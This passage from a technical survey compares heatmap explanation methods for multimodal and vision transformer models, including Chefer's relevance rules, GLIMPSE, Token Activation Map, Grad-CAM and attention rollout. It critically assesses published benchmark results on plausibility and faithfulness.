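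The old matrix remains in the sum because the residual connection carries each token's previous vector forward. The first product accounts for earlier mixing, so if the dog patch draws on the cat patch, it also receives whatever the cat patch had drawn from the grass. The second product does the same across modalities. If "colour" draws on "dog" and "dog" has already drawn on a patch, "colour" also depends partly on that patch.

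For cross-attention, in which tokens of $s$ draw on tokens of $q$, the rules are

$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\bar R^{ss})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{qq},\qquad R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{qs}.$$

The right-hand factor of the first product, $\bar R^{qq}$, passes the relevance of a patch token on to the other patches that had already contributed to it. The second rule covers patches that already contain information from the text. A word that takes information from such a patch also receives information from other words.

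The bars over $R$ denote normalisation. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add the identity back. They do this because gradients make the accumulated values small, and they want a token's own content to count as much as the content mixed in from other tokens. This resembles the equal split between attention and the identity in attention rollout, and it can have a large effect.

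Suppose the word "dog" has a weighted cross-attention of 0.15 on the dog patch and 0 on the cat patch. Before that, one layer of image self-attention gave the dog patch a value of 0.03 from itself and 0.01 from the cat, and gave the cat patch the reverse. The example leaves out the text side because its single word would multiply every result by the same factor.

| | Row for the dog patch: dog, cat | Relevance to the word "dog": dog, cat | Cat's share |
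|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 1.03, 0.01 | 0.1545, 0.0015 | 1% |
| With normalisation | 1.75, 0.25 | 0.2625, 0.0375 | 12.5% |

Normalisation raises the cat's share from about 1% to 12.5%, although the attention weights and gradients don't change. The larger share is right only if the dog patch took half its content from the attention layer, and the calculation doesn't measure whether it did.

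The heatmap is one row of the final record. In LXMERT, an early question-answering model with cross-attention in both directions, it is the class token's row of $R^{ti}$. In DETR, an object detector, each detected object has its own row. A large vision-language model such as LLaVA puts all the tokens in one sequence, so it needs only a single matrix and the first self-attention rule. As with raw attention, the heatmap is the row for the position from which the model predicts the explained word.

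Chefer and colleagues tested DETR's heatmaps by using them as object outlines on COCO. Average precision was 13.1 with their rules, 7.2 with the best earlier method and 5.6 with raw attention. They lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 because heatmaps often have gaps. These scores measure plausibility, so their deletion tests on LXMERT are better evidence of faithfulness.

### Keeping image and text separate

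*Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (Cui, Fan and Chen, May 2026) proposes a simpler alternative to Chefer's rules. Both apply to what the paper calls heterogenous attention. The term covers cross-attention and any self-attention that follows it, because the tokens there already contain information from both sources.

Their method keeps two records for every token, one for each original source. At a heterogenous layer, a token's new record for a source is its old record plus $\bar A$ times the records of the tokens it draws on. In the example above, this gives the values without normalisation. The method also drops the left-hand factor $(\bar R^{ss})^{\top}$. Cui and colleagues say that Chefer and colleagues defined this factor without justifying it. The objection is reasonable because the transpose gives word A credit for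 a patch when word B, which had received information from A, attends to that patch, even if A never received anything from the patch itself.

The evidence that the simpler rules are better is weak. On the DETR test, Cui and colleagues got an average precision of 11.6 with positive gradients, against 13.1 for Chefer's rules. Restoring the normalisation raised their score to 13.2. They argue that the automatic threshold used to turn heatmaps into outlines favours noisy maps. At 0.3 times that threshold, their method scored 8.9 and Chefer's 7.1.

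Cui and colleagues chose the lower threshold because the resulting outlines looked most like their heatmaps. All the methods based on attention and gradients except the absolute-gradient version scored lower at this threshold than at the standard one, so it is hard to accept the lower threshold as the fairer test. They also concede that their deletion-style tests on LXMERT don't fully reflect the advantage they claim, and they tested no large vision-language model.

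Their choice of target is more useful. They kept negative gradients and explained the difference between the logits of two possible answers, such as "yes" minus "no". When the question was "Is there a zebra?", the zebra counted towards "yes" and an elephant in the same picture counted towards "no". Maps for a single logit were much harder to interpret. The same approach suits other pairs of answers, such as "brown" and "black". It also avoids the choice between logits and log-probabilities, because subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels softmax's normalising term.

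### GLIMPSE: one heatmap for a whole answer

Chefer's rules explain one score at a time, but a large vision-language model may answer in several sentences. Shen designed GLIMPSE to produce one map for the full response. It uses the attention weights in all the language model's layers and the gradients of each generated token's logit with respect to those weights, which takes one backward pass per token.

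Within a layer, GLIMPSE multiplies attention by its positive gradient, as before, but gives some heads more weight than others. A head counts more if its attention is high where its gradients are positive. GLIMPSE then rescales each row of the combined matrix $E_\ell$ and updates the running record for layer $\ell$ by

$$R\leftarrow R+(I+\alpha_\ell E_\ell)R .$$

In Shen's main setting, the layer weight $\alpha_\ell$ is proportional to the total size of the layer's gradients times $e^{0.2\ell}$. If two layers are 20 apart and have equal gradients, the deeper one gets about 55 times the weight.

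To combine the tokens' maps, GLIMPSE multiplies each token's probability $p_t$ by $a_t$, its average relevance to the words of the question, then scales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the answer is "brown fur", with these invented values.

| | $p_t$ | $a_t$ | Weight | Dog | Cat | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brown" | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "fur" | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
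| Whole answer | | | | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

Weighting by probability can hide the words that most need explaining. In one of Shen's examples, the model listed noodles among the food on a table that had none. The word had a low probability, so its map contributed little to the map for the whole answer. Shen counts this as an advantage, and it is one for summarizing the well-supported parts of the answer, but someone investigating the error would need the separate map for "noodles". A high probability also doesn't show that a word depended on the image, since the language model may have predicted it from the sentence alone.

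### Token Activation Map: decoding the patches

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the vectors leaving the language model's last layer at the patch positions and treats them as if the model were about to predict a word there. The method uses neither gradients nor attention weights.

A language model computes a word's logit by taking the dot product of its final vector and that word's trained weights, $w$. The Token Activation Map does the same with each patch's final vector $f_i$ and keeps the positive results, $A_i = \max(0, f_i\cdot w)$. The map for "brown" therefore highlights patches whose vectors give "brown" a positive logit. Other work calls this kind of decoding the logit lens.

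These maps often highlight objects named earlier in the answer. In one example from Li and colleagues, the map for "fork" also covered a plate that the caption had already mentioned. To remove this interference, they average the maps of the preceding prompt and answer tokens, giving more weight to tokens that are more relevant to the current word and none to earlier copies of it. They subtract a multiple $s$ of this average $\mathcal E$, choosing $s$ so that the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible:

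$$s=\frac{\sum_i A_i\mathcal E_i}{\sum_i \mathcal E_i^2},\qquad \bar A_i=\max(0,\,A_i-s\,\mathcal E_i).$$

A filter then removes isolated bright spots. Suppose the model has written "a dog and a cat", and the only relevant word before "cat" is "dog". The table below shows the calculation for the dog and cat patches without the filter. The last row applies the same calculation to "brown" in the answer "The dog is brown".

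| Explained word | Raw map: dog, cat | Map of earlier word "dog": dog, cat | $s$ | Result: dog, cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1 | 0, 0.4 |
| "brown" | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0, 0.02 |

The subtraction works well for "cat". For "brown", it removes the dog patch, which contains the colour, because "dog" had already highlighted it. Two words can have similar maps because one interferes with the other or because both depend on the same part of the image, and the subtraction removes the overlap in either case. Li and colleagues call this step "estimated causal inference", but it doesn't change anything in the model and measure the effect.

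The method's link to the answer is also indirect. The model predicts the next word from the final vector at the answer position, and no later layer uses the patches' final vectors, so deleting them would leave the answer unchanged. Earlier vectors at the same positions do feed into the answer and may resemble the final ones, so the map can still be informative, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If the image precedes the question, as it usually does, the raw map for "brown" is the same whatever the question is, and the question affects the result only through the subtraction.

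The baseline that Li and colleagues label Grad-CAM requires similar caution. They treat it as identical to the raw map because the gradient reduces to the weights $w$. The gradient does so for a word's score computed at the patch position, but not for the score from which the model generated the word. The baseline also should not be used as a substitute for vision-encoder Grad-CAM.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, a predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, on COCO captions. For words that name objects, they measured the map's overlap with human-drawn outlines. For function words such as "the" and "and", they measured how much of the map stayed dark. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is high only when both scores are high.

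| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.20% | 92.87% | 15.07% |
| Raw map | 21.23% | 51.93% | 30.14% |
| Raw map with subtraction only | 22.41% | 69.03% | 33.84% |
| Token Activation Map | 27.37% | 68.44% | 39.10% |

Subtraction mostly removed highlights from the maps for function words and raised the score for objects by only about one point. Both measures assess plausibility. A model may need the image to choose between "he" and "she", so a dark map for a function word isn't always correct. Shen found that function words often had clear and meaningful maps, and kept these words when combining the tokens of an answer.

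Li and colleagues rejected deletion tests because covering part of the image changes the generated text, leaving no fixed output to compare. But a tester can keep the original answer fixed and compute its probability for each altered image, as Shen's tests of GLIMPSE essentially do. Li and colleagues also objected that repeating the test for every token takes too many runs. This objection is more serious, but it is a reason to test fewer words, and measuring overlap with an outline is still no substitute for a deletion test.

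The Token Activation Map produces a separate map for each generated token and has no rule for merging them into one map for the whole answer. When a word or phrase consists of several tokens, Li and colleagues use the highest overlap among those tokens' maps, which suits a test of location but doesn't produce a combined heatmap.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, changed both steps. A single patch may cover only a small part of an object and decode to an unrelated word, so they ran the model on the image at several sizes and averaged the maps. They also measured the relevance of earlier tokens by comparing lists of the model's top predictions. Their combined score on the same test was 44.45%.

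Liang and colleagues' subtraction gives the most weight to the earlier tokens that are *least* relevant to the current word, whereas the Token Activation Map gives the most weight to the most relevant ones. Both methods improve on the raw map by the same plausibility measure, so that measure can't show which earlier words, if any, interfere. Liang and colleagues describe their maps as more faithful, but that description doesn't show it either.

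### The choice of layer

The main weakness of fused-layer attribution is that its results depend heavily on which layer is used. For ALBEF, Li and colleagues compared all six fused layers on validation images and found that the third located described objects most accurately. X-VLM, a model with a similar design, uses its fourth. Choosing a layer by how well it matches human-drawn boxes favours heatmaps that look plausible to people. The layer that best locates a described object, such as "the man with his head down", may also be a poor choice for other questions, such as one about the weather.

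The layer number means little for another model, since models combine image and text at different points. A model may also use the image at different depths for different tasks. If it has already moved the visual information into its representations of the question's words, the answer can depend on the image even when attention from the answer position to the image patches shows almost nothing useful.

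Propagating through all the layers avoids having to choose one but can make the heatmap worse. Shen tested this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, using questions for which people had uncovered parts of a blurred image until they could answer. The first score in the table is the heatmap's average value where people looked most, in standard deviations above the heatmap's mean. The other two are the areas under the deletion and insertion curves over the first 30% of patches, computed from the log-probability of the model's original answer.

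| Method | Match with people (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Chefer's rules, all layers | −0.205 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer's rules, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention map | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Chefer's rules did worse than raw attention on every measure when applied to all the layers. Limiting them to the last 12 layers made them better than raw attention on every measure, though only barely on deletion. Shen attributes the poor results with all the layers to noise that builds up from the early ones. The rules add only positive values, so small errors cannot cancel out, and each further layer can spread them to more tokens.

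GLIMPSE had the best scores of the automatic methods, and its depth weighting accounts for much of that. Without depth weighting, its score for agreement with people fell from 1.014 to −0.210, whereas replacing the head weights with a plain average lowered it only to 0.950. The deletion and insertion results make the evidence for GLIMPSE's faithfulness stronger than the evidence for the Token Activation Map's. But Shen reported the settings that gave the best scores, which may make GLIMPSE look better against methods that had less tuning. The preference for deep layers comes from a fixed formula, and a model whose answer is determined in earlier layers may need a different one.

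A fairer way to choose a layer or range of layers is to run deletion tests on examples from the intended task, then keep that choice fixed for new examples.

### What a late patch token contains

Even with the right layer, a high value on the dog's token may not mean that the dog's pixels mattered, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. ALBEF's simple heatmap does not correct for this mixing. If the dog's token got 60% of its content from the dog's pixels and 40% from the cat's, tracing the earlier map of (0.15, 0, 0, 0) back to the image would give (0.09, 0.06, 0, 0).

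Chefer and colleagues' rules account for earlier mixing, but only in the layers where they are applied. Starting at the first layer of the language model therefore assumes that each patch token contains information only from its own square of the image. One can extend the calculation back through the vision encoder, but this adds more layers and more accumulated noise.

The Token Activation Map is more exposed to this problem because its patch vectors have also passed through the whole language model. The language model is causal and the patches usually run from top left to bottom right, so it can carry information about something near the top of the picture into tokens further down. Only the vision encoder can carry information in the other direction.

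Removing the highlighted token tests whether the model uses that token, while covering the highlighted pixels tests whether it uses that part of the image. If a sky token has absorbed information about the dog, removing it may lower the score for "brown", while painting over the sky leaves the score unchanged. The heatmap would then be faithful to the model's use of its tokens but misleading about where the visual evidence is. Covering pixels is the more relevant test because users see the heatmap drawn over the photograph.

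### Whether a fused layer shows interaction

Fused layers might seem to show how image and text inputs work together, which separate explanations of each cannot. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that separate explanations are inadequate for multimodal models. In its example, a system diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a written report. One heatmap highlights the lungs and another highlights words in the report, so a doctor may conclude that the system used both, when it may have relied on a phrase in the report and ignored the X-ray.

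Agarwal extends the criticism to cross-attention, which shows where a model aligns words and image regions but not whether one changes the effect of the other. Gradients improve on this by connecting the attention weights to the output, but they still don't isolate this interaction.

Suppose a score depends on one image cue, such as the dog patch, and one word, such as "dog" in the question. The table shows the probability of "brown" for two imaginary models when both cues are present, when only one is, and when neither is. The interaction is the score with both cues, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither.

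| | Both | Image cue only | Word only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs both cues | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Model that adds the cues | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

For the model that needs both cues, removing either one lowers the score by 0.8, so measuring importance by removal credits them with 1.6 in total, twice the actual gain. Adding either cue to an empty input changes nothing, so measuring by addition credits them with 0. Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result, average each cue's contribution over both orders of adding them, which gives each cue 0.4. This is a reasonable convention, but the model contains no separate image and word shares to discover. Shapley values also give each cue 0.4 in the second model, so they can't show on their own which model needs the cues together.

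A fused layer's value for the word "dog" and the dog patch can be positive even when the word makes no difference to the patch's effect. The patch might push the score towards "brown" by the same amount whichever word drew on it. Detecting an interaction requires comparing the four conditions in the table, for instance by covering the dog and replacing "dog" with a neutral word, separately and together.

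The interaction also depends on the scale of the target score. If the four probabilities were 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the interaction would be 0.4. In log-probabilities it would be 0, because each cue triples the probability whether or not the other is present. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore needs to state the target score and how each cue was removed.

Agarwal proposes tests based on removing inputs. One replaces a whole modality with a neutral input, such as a blank image, and compares the change in the model's output, $\Delta f$, with the change in the explanation, $\Delta E$. For some constants $\alpha>0$ and $\beta\ge 0$, he requires

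$$\Delta E \ge \alpha\,\Delta f-\beta .$$

This catches an explanation that barely changes when the model loses evidence it needed. Agarwal also wants the explanation to stay the same when the model did not use the image, but the inequality sets no upper limit on $\Delta E$, so a heatmap that changes wildly for every blank image would pass. The output change is informative even without the heatmap. If the system still diagnoses pneumonia with the same confidence from a blank X-ray, a bright spot on the lungs is poor evidence that it used the image.

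## Comparative tests on vision encoders

Most direct comparisons of Grad-CAM with attention methods use standalone image models, mainly classifiers built from the same kinds of layers as the vision encoders in multimodal models. Such tests can show how well each method locates an object, how stable its heatmap is and how closely it tracks the model's output. None of the models below receives text, so the tests can't show whether a heatmap would change with the question. Fused-layer attribution can't be tested on them either, because they have no layers that combine image and text.

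The results also carry over unevenly to multimodal models. Rollout through a given encoder does not depend on what follows it, whereas Grad-CAM's gradient would start from a different target score.

### Locating objects

Nishankar and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons in August 2026, covering 13 methods, eight pretrained classifiers and 1,000 photographs. They tested Rollout only on ViT-B/16, the smallest of the original Vision Transformers, so only that model allows a direct comparison with Grad-CAM. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box around the object in 93% of the photographs. Rollout's did so in 64%, barely above the roughly 60% expected from a random point.

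Rollout's map on this model is nearly uniform. It scored 0.126 on a measure of concentration where a uniform map scores 0, while Grad-CAM scored 0.706. AttnLRP, which traces the class score backwards through the attention layers, scored 0.83 in the pointing game. It starts from a target score, so it isn't attention-based attribution in the sense used here. Its result suggests that the attention layers contain more information about the object's location than rollout extracts.

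The table also includes the stricter, energy-based score (the share of the heatmap that falls on the object) and a second method, VarGrad. VarGrad adds noise to the image and measures how much each pixel's gradient varies.

| Model | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
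| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random | about 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored perfectly in the pointing game, although only about half of its heatmap was on the object. Most of the boxes are near the centre of the image, which favours any compact spot there. Swin-B's final grid also has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to follow the object's outline.

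Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's lead largely disappears under the stricter score. That is fair across the eight models, since VarGrad ties or beats Grad-CAM on five of them. But on ViT-B/16, the design closest to CLIP's transformer encoder, Grad-CAM scored 0.56, while the five other methods they scored reached at most 0.44. They did not compute this score for rollout.

Grad-CAM fails by both measures on EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear operation that needs less compute. On the larger version, its brightest point landed in the box less often than a random point would. EfficientViT ends in the same 7 by 7 grid as Swin-B, so grid size isn't the cause. In 20 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's final activations were spread more evenly over the grid than Swin-B's, and they think this leads Grad-CAM to put its peak in the wrong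 place. VarGrad scored 0.57 on the same model, so another method can still recover the object's location.

All 33 published pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. Scores from 50 images would always follow that pattern, but scores from 1,000 images, rounded to two decimals, would be very unlikely to. The scores for these three models may therefore come from far fewer images than the paper states. The ViT-B/16 scores don't show the pattern.

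Grad-CAM also located its target better than rollout in a medical study. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs, using a convolutional network with six transformer layers in the middle. Across 200 images, 87% of Grad-CAM's heatmap lay on the ulcer, against 10% of rollout's. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM scored 0.959 and rollout 0.866. The ulcers fill only a small part of each picture, so even rollout's 10% may be well above what a uniform map would get. Grad-CAM also had an easier task here than on a classifier, because the network was trained to mark the ulcer's pixels.

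Rollout scored higher than Grad-CAM on one location measure, the IoU between the thresholded map and the ulcer (0.053 versus 0.011). A heatmap can have 87% of its value on the ulcer and still score 0.011 if the threshold keeps only a tiny bright core. Both scores are too low for either map to serve as an outline of the ulcer.

### Stability

Nishankar and colleagues also made three slightly altered copies of each image and measured the largest change in each method's heatmap. On ViT-B/16, rollout was more stable, scoring 0.090 against 1.939 for Grad-CAM.

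That gap of more than twentyfold depends heavily on the software. When they reran Grad-CAM on 100 images with their own short implementation, its average fell to 0.27, a difference they attribute to the code and the choice of target layer. Rollout is still about three times as stable by that figure, but a flat map has little that can change, and a map that did not depend on the image would be perfectly stable. High stability is therefore useful only in a heatmap that has already passed some test of faithfulness.

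### Deletion and insertion

The best result for rollout comes from *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, published in May 2026. It tested ViT-Tiny, a transformer with 5.4 million parameters, trained from scratch to sort wafer maps into nine classes. Wafer maps are images of 64 by 64 pixels that show which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. The deletion and insertion tests set missing pixels to zero and measured the probability of the predicted class.

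| Order of pixels on ViT-Tiny | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |

Rollout clearly found pixels that mattered to the model. Combining the layers helped, since rollout scored 0.211 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.367 for the last layer's raw attention over three training runs. RISE did much better, at 0.093, so rollout still missed much of what the output depended on.

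Grad-CAM's pixel ranking did no better than a random order, but the cause may be a badly chosen layer. The audit applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer of a model that classifies from the class token, where it gives a blank heatmap, as it does on CLIP. One figure in the paper shows a blank Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny, captioned as expected for a non-convolutional model. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so they are deleted in an arbitrary order, which would explain the near-random scores. The published check for non-zero gradients names layers only in the two convolutional networks. The table is therefore good evidence that rollout beats a random order on this model, but only weak evidence that it beats a working Grad-CAM.

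Rollout's advantage also depended on how pixels were removed. With blurring instead of zeroing, its deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while the score for Grad-CAM on a small convolutional network rose only from 0.486 to 0.559, which put Grad-CAM ahead. Zeroing suits wafer maps better because zero is their background value and blurring can leave part of a defect visible. Photographs have no such neutral value, so rollout's lead under zeroing may not carry over to them.

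The audit's second dataset, MVTec, consists of photographs of industrial objects and materials, some with defects. On MVTec, rollout on a pretrained ViT-Tiny had a deletion score of 0.770, and Grad-CAM on three other models scored between 0.413 and 0.671. The advantage of attention did not hold here, but the comparison changes both the model and the method, because the audit did not run Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny for this dataset. It also trained each model only once.

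The task may also distort the MVTec scores. A model that classifies images as "good" or "defective" may treat a blacked-out patch as another defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high regardless of the order in which patches are removed. RISE, which did best on the wafer maps, scored 0.938 on one of the MVTec models. Among the methods designed for each model, Rollout would have ranked first on plausibility because it overlapped most with the marked defects, with an IoU of 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM.

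Asare and colleagues found that rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM on the foot-ulcer model. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. Over 200 images, rollout scored −0.069 and Grad-CAM scored −0.116 (p = 0.038), an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

The negative totals complicate this result. Asare and colleagues treat values closer to zero as more faithful. If the curves cover the whole image, however, a random order would average zero, because insertion and deletion would give the same area on average. So Rollout might have come closer to zero because its diffuse map resembles a random order. If the curves stop early, negative totals are less surprising, as in the tests of Grad-ECLIP on CLIP.

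In an earlier round with 50 images, rollout and Grad-CAM had the same insertion score, 0.0101, and their deletion scores of 0.0184 and 0.0203 did not differ significantly (p = 0.058). Asare and colleagues write that they needed the larger sample to establish significance. Enlarging a sample after a result narrowly misses significance makes a false positive more likely than the p-value suggests. The scores from the small sample are also about a tenth as large as those from the full one, a surprisingly big change for the same model and test.

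### CLIP without its text encoder

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, from a 2026 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, includes a CLIP encoder among its models. It tested 11 methods, none of them attention-based, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The benchmark removed CLIP's text encoder before computing the heatmaps, so its scores don't measure how Grad-CAM responds to a caption. They do show how much Grad-CAM's ranking depends on the metric.

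| Model | Insertion score and rank among 11 methods | Deletion score and rank among 11 methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.630, 1st | 0.165, 11th |
| ViT-Base | 0.525, 1st | 0.138, 4th |
| CLIP | 0.384, 2nd | 0.248, 11th |

On CLIP, Grad-CAM was second best at insertion and worst at deletion, probably largely because insertion tends to favour spread-out heatmaps and deletion tends to favour sharper ones. This version of CLIP divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, so Grad-CAM's map consists of large smooth areas, whereas methods that score single pixels produce scattered dots. A method that follows gradients along randomly chosen directions had the worst average rank of all 11 methods on CLIP, but it scored 0.106 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with Grad-CAM's 0.248.

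Grad-CAM's average rank on CLIP was 3.67, the third best. That average covers six measures, two of which have identical values in every row of the results. Grad-CAM comes first on both, so counting the pair once would worsen its average rank to 4.2.

### A faithfulness measure that could not separate the methods

Deletion and insertion scores differ between methods. Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation, which alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with more heatmap value cause larger changes in the output. A faithful map should give a clearly positive correlation, but the averages for all combinations of method and model lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each model and checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance, found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57).

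The settings go a long way towards explaining this. Each set contained 224 pixels, about 0.4% of the image, and altering so few scattered pixels usually has little effect on a classifier. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets per image, down from the software's default of 100, to keep the computation manageable. If 20 pairs of numbers are unrelated, their correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about

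$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20-1}} \approx 0.23 .$$

The standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25, so the scores for single images were about as variable as pure noise. The test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57), but a test this noisy could easily miss one. The result also doesn't apply directly to rollout, which was left out because the test required methods that ran on all eight models.

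A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time and again compares heatmap values with changes in the output. On ViT-B/16, rollout scored −0.120, the lowest of the 13 methods, and Grad-CAM scored 0.013, which reverses the result on wafer maps. Differences between methods on this measure were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so the low score is a reason to doubt rollout, but not proof that it is less faithful.

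### Why the tests disagree

No study changes one factor at a time, so it is unclear why the studies disagree about rollout's faithfulness. The choice of target layer alone could explain Grad-CAM's near-random result on ViT-Tiny. In the foot-ulcer study, Grad-CAM used convolutional activations, while rollout used the transformer layers. Retraining the model without those transformer layers barely changed its average overlap score (0.808 against 0.804). The retrained network may have learned to compensate, so this doesn't prove that the original model didn't use them. Still, because the task doesn't require those layers, a map of their attention may explain the whole model poorly.

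The models also differ in size and training. ViT-Tiny is much smaller than ViT-B/16 and was trained only on wafer maps, which it divides into 4×4-pixel patches. Its rollout maps had small bright spots that moved with the defect, whereas ViT-B/16's were almost flat. Both models have 12 layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the flattening. Size may also affect Grad-CAM, which did worse on the larger EfficientViT than on the smaller one, but Nishankar and colleagues note that their comparison can't separate the effects of size and design.

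The kind of image can reverse a ranking even when the method and model architecture stay the same. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had the best insertion score of the 11 methods in the CVPR benchmark and the worst deletion score. On small microscope images of tissue, with a ResNet-50 trained on such images, Grad-CAM had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score. A wafer map, which shows a compact defect on an empty background, differs from an ordinary photograph at least as much as these tissue images do.

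Grad-CAM's advantage in locating objects has better support than any claim about faithfulness. It put its brightest point on the target more often than rollout did on both ViT-B/16 and the foot-ulcer model, despite very different models and tasks. This is evidence of plausibility, and it assumes that Grad-CAM is applied at a layer whose patches affect the score. Grad-CAM's weakness on linear attention also appears under both location measures, but it doesn't apply to encoders with ordinary softmax attention, such as CLIP's.

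Neither Grad-CAM nor rollout is consistently more faithful across models, images and metrics. Rollout beat a random order by a large margin on wafer maps, so it can carry information about what a model uses, but it may carry very little on another encoder. Including a random order in the deletion test on that encoder would reveal this, and would also expose a Grad-CAM map taken from the wrong layer.

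## Comparative tests on full multimodal models

Standalone encoders receive no text, so comparing explanations of a particular phrase or answer requires a full multimodal model. The tests of 2021 and 2022 mostly checked whether a heatmap highlighted the object a phrase described. Newer tests use large vision-language models and focus more on whether the highlighted evidence affects the answer.

### Two heatmaps from ALBEF

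Li and colleagues' 2021 paper introducing ALBEF contains the closest thing to a direct comparison of a vision encoder with a fused layer. They tested the model's heatmaps on RefCOCO+, a set of photographs with phrases that each describe one object, such as "green shirt". An object detector proposes boxes, the heatmap ranks them, and the score is the percentage of phrases for which the right box comes first. Before the test, ALBEF was trained further on photographs and phrases from this dataset, but without any boxes.

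| Heatmap | Validation | Test A (people) | Test B (other objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 34.29 | 36.91 | 33.56 |
| Image encoder, last layer | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| Third fused layer | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

The fused layer leads by about six or seven points on every split, but the two heatmaps also explain different scores. The encoder heatmap explains the contrastive score $s_{\text{itc}}$, and the fused one explains the matching score $s_{\text{itm}}$, which is more accurate at telling whether an image and a text belong together. When Li and colleagues searched for the photograph that matched a caption, re-ranking the candidates by $s_{\text{itm}}$ raised the average recall from 90.95% to about 94%. Some of the fused layer's lead may therefore come from explaining a more accurate score.

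The fused heatmap also benefited from the search over all six fused layers, while Li and colleagues report results for only the last encoder layer. Both heatmaps multiply attention weights by gradients, so the comparison doesn't test standard Grad-CAM, which uses activations.

Ranking boxes measures localization, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Li and colleagues also compared the fused-layer heatmaps with human data on 1,374 questions. For each question, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had uncovered parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer. The heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.205 with the uncovered areas, which Li and colleagues call high, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. They computed the heatmaps for the correct answers, so when ALBEF was wrong, the heatmap explained an answer the model hadn't given.

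### Separating the target from the layer

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on ALBEF without the extra training. They also tested a second way of choosing a box, without a heatmap, and their results help to separate the effect of the target score from that of the layer. This method isolates each proposed box, once by cropping the image to it and once by blurring everything else, and picks the box whose isolated images best match the phrase. RefCOCOg is a related dataset with longer phrases.

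| Method and target score | RefCOCOg | RefCOCO+ test A | RefCOCO+ test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, $s_{\text{itc}}$ | 47.53 | 44.60 | 36.00 |
| Grad-CAM, $s_{\text{itm}}$ | 55.92 | 61.75 | 42.79 |
| Isolated boxes, $s_{\text{itc}}$ | 54.07 | 45.90 | 39.58 |
| Isolated boxes, $s_{\text{itm}}$ | 55.21 | 51.82 | 42.63 |

For isolated boxes, switching from $s_{\text{itc}}$ to $s_{\text{itm}}$ changes only the score, and accuracy rises by 1.1, 5.9 and 3.1 points. For Grad-CAM, the same switch also moves the heatmap from the image encoder to a fused layer, and accuracy rises by 8.4, 17.2 and 6.8 points. If the better score helps both methods equally, the move to a fused layer accounts for the remaining 7.3, 11.2 and 3.7 points. These are rough estimates because that assumption may not hold, but they suggest that the fused layer itself helps locate objects, beyond the gain from the better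 score.

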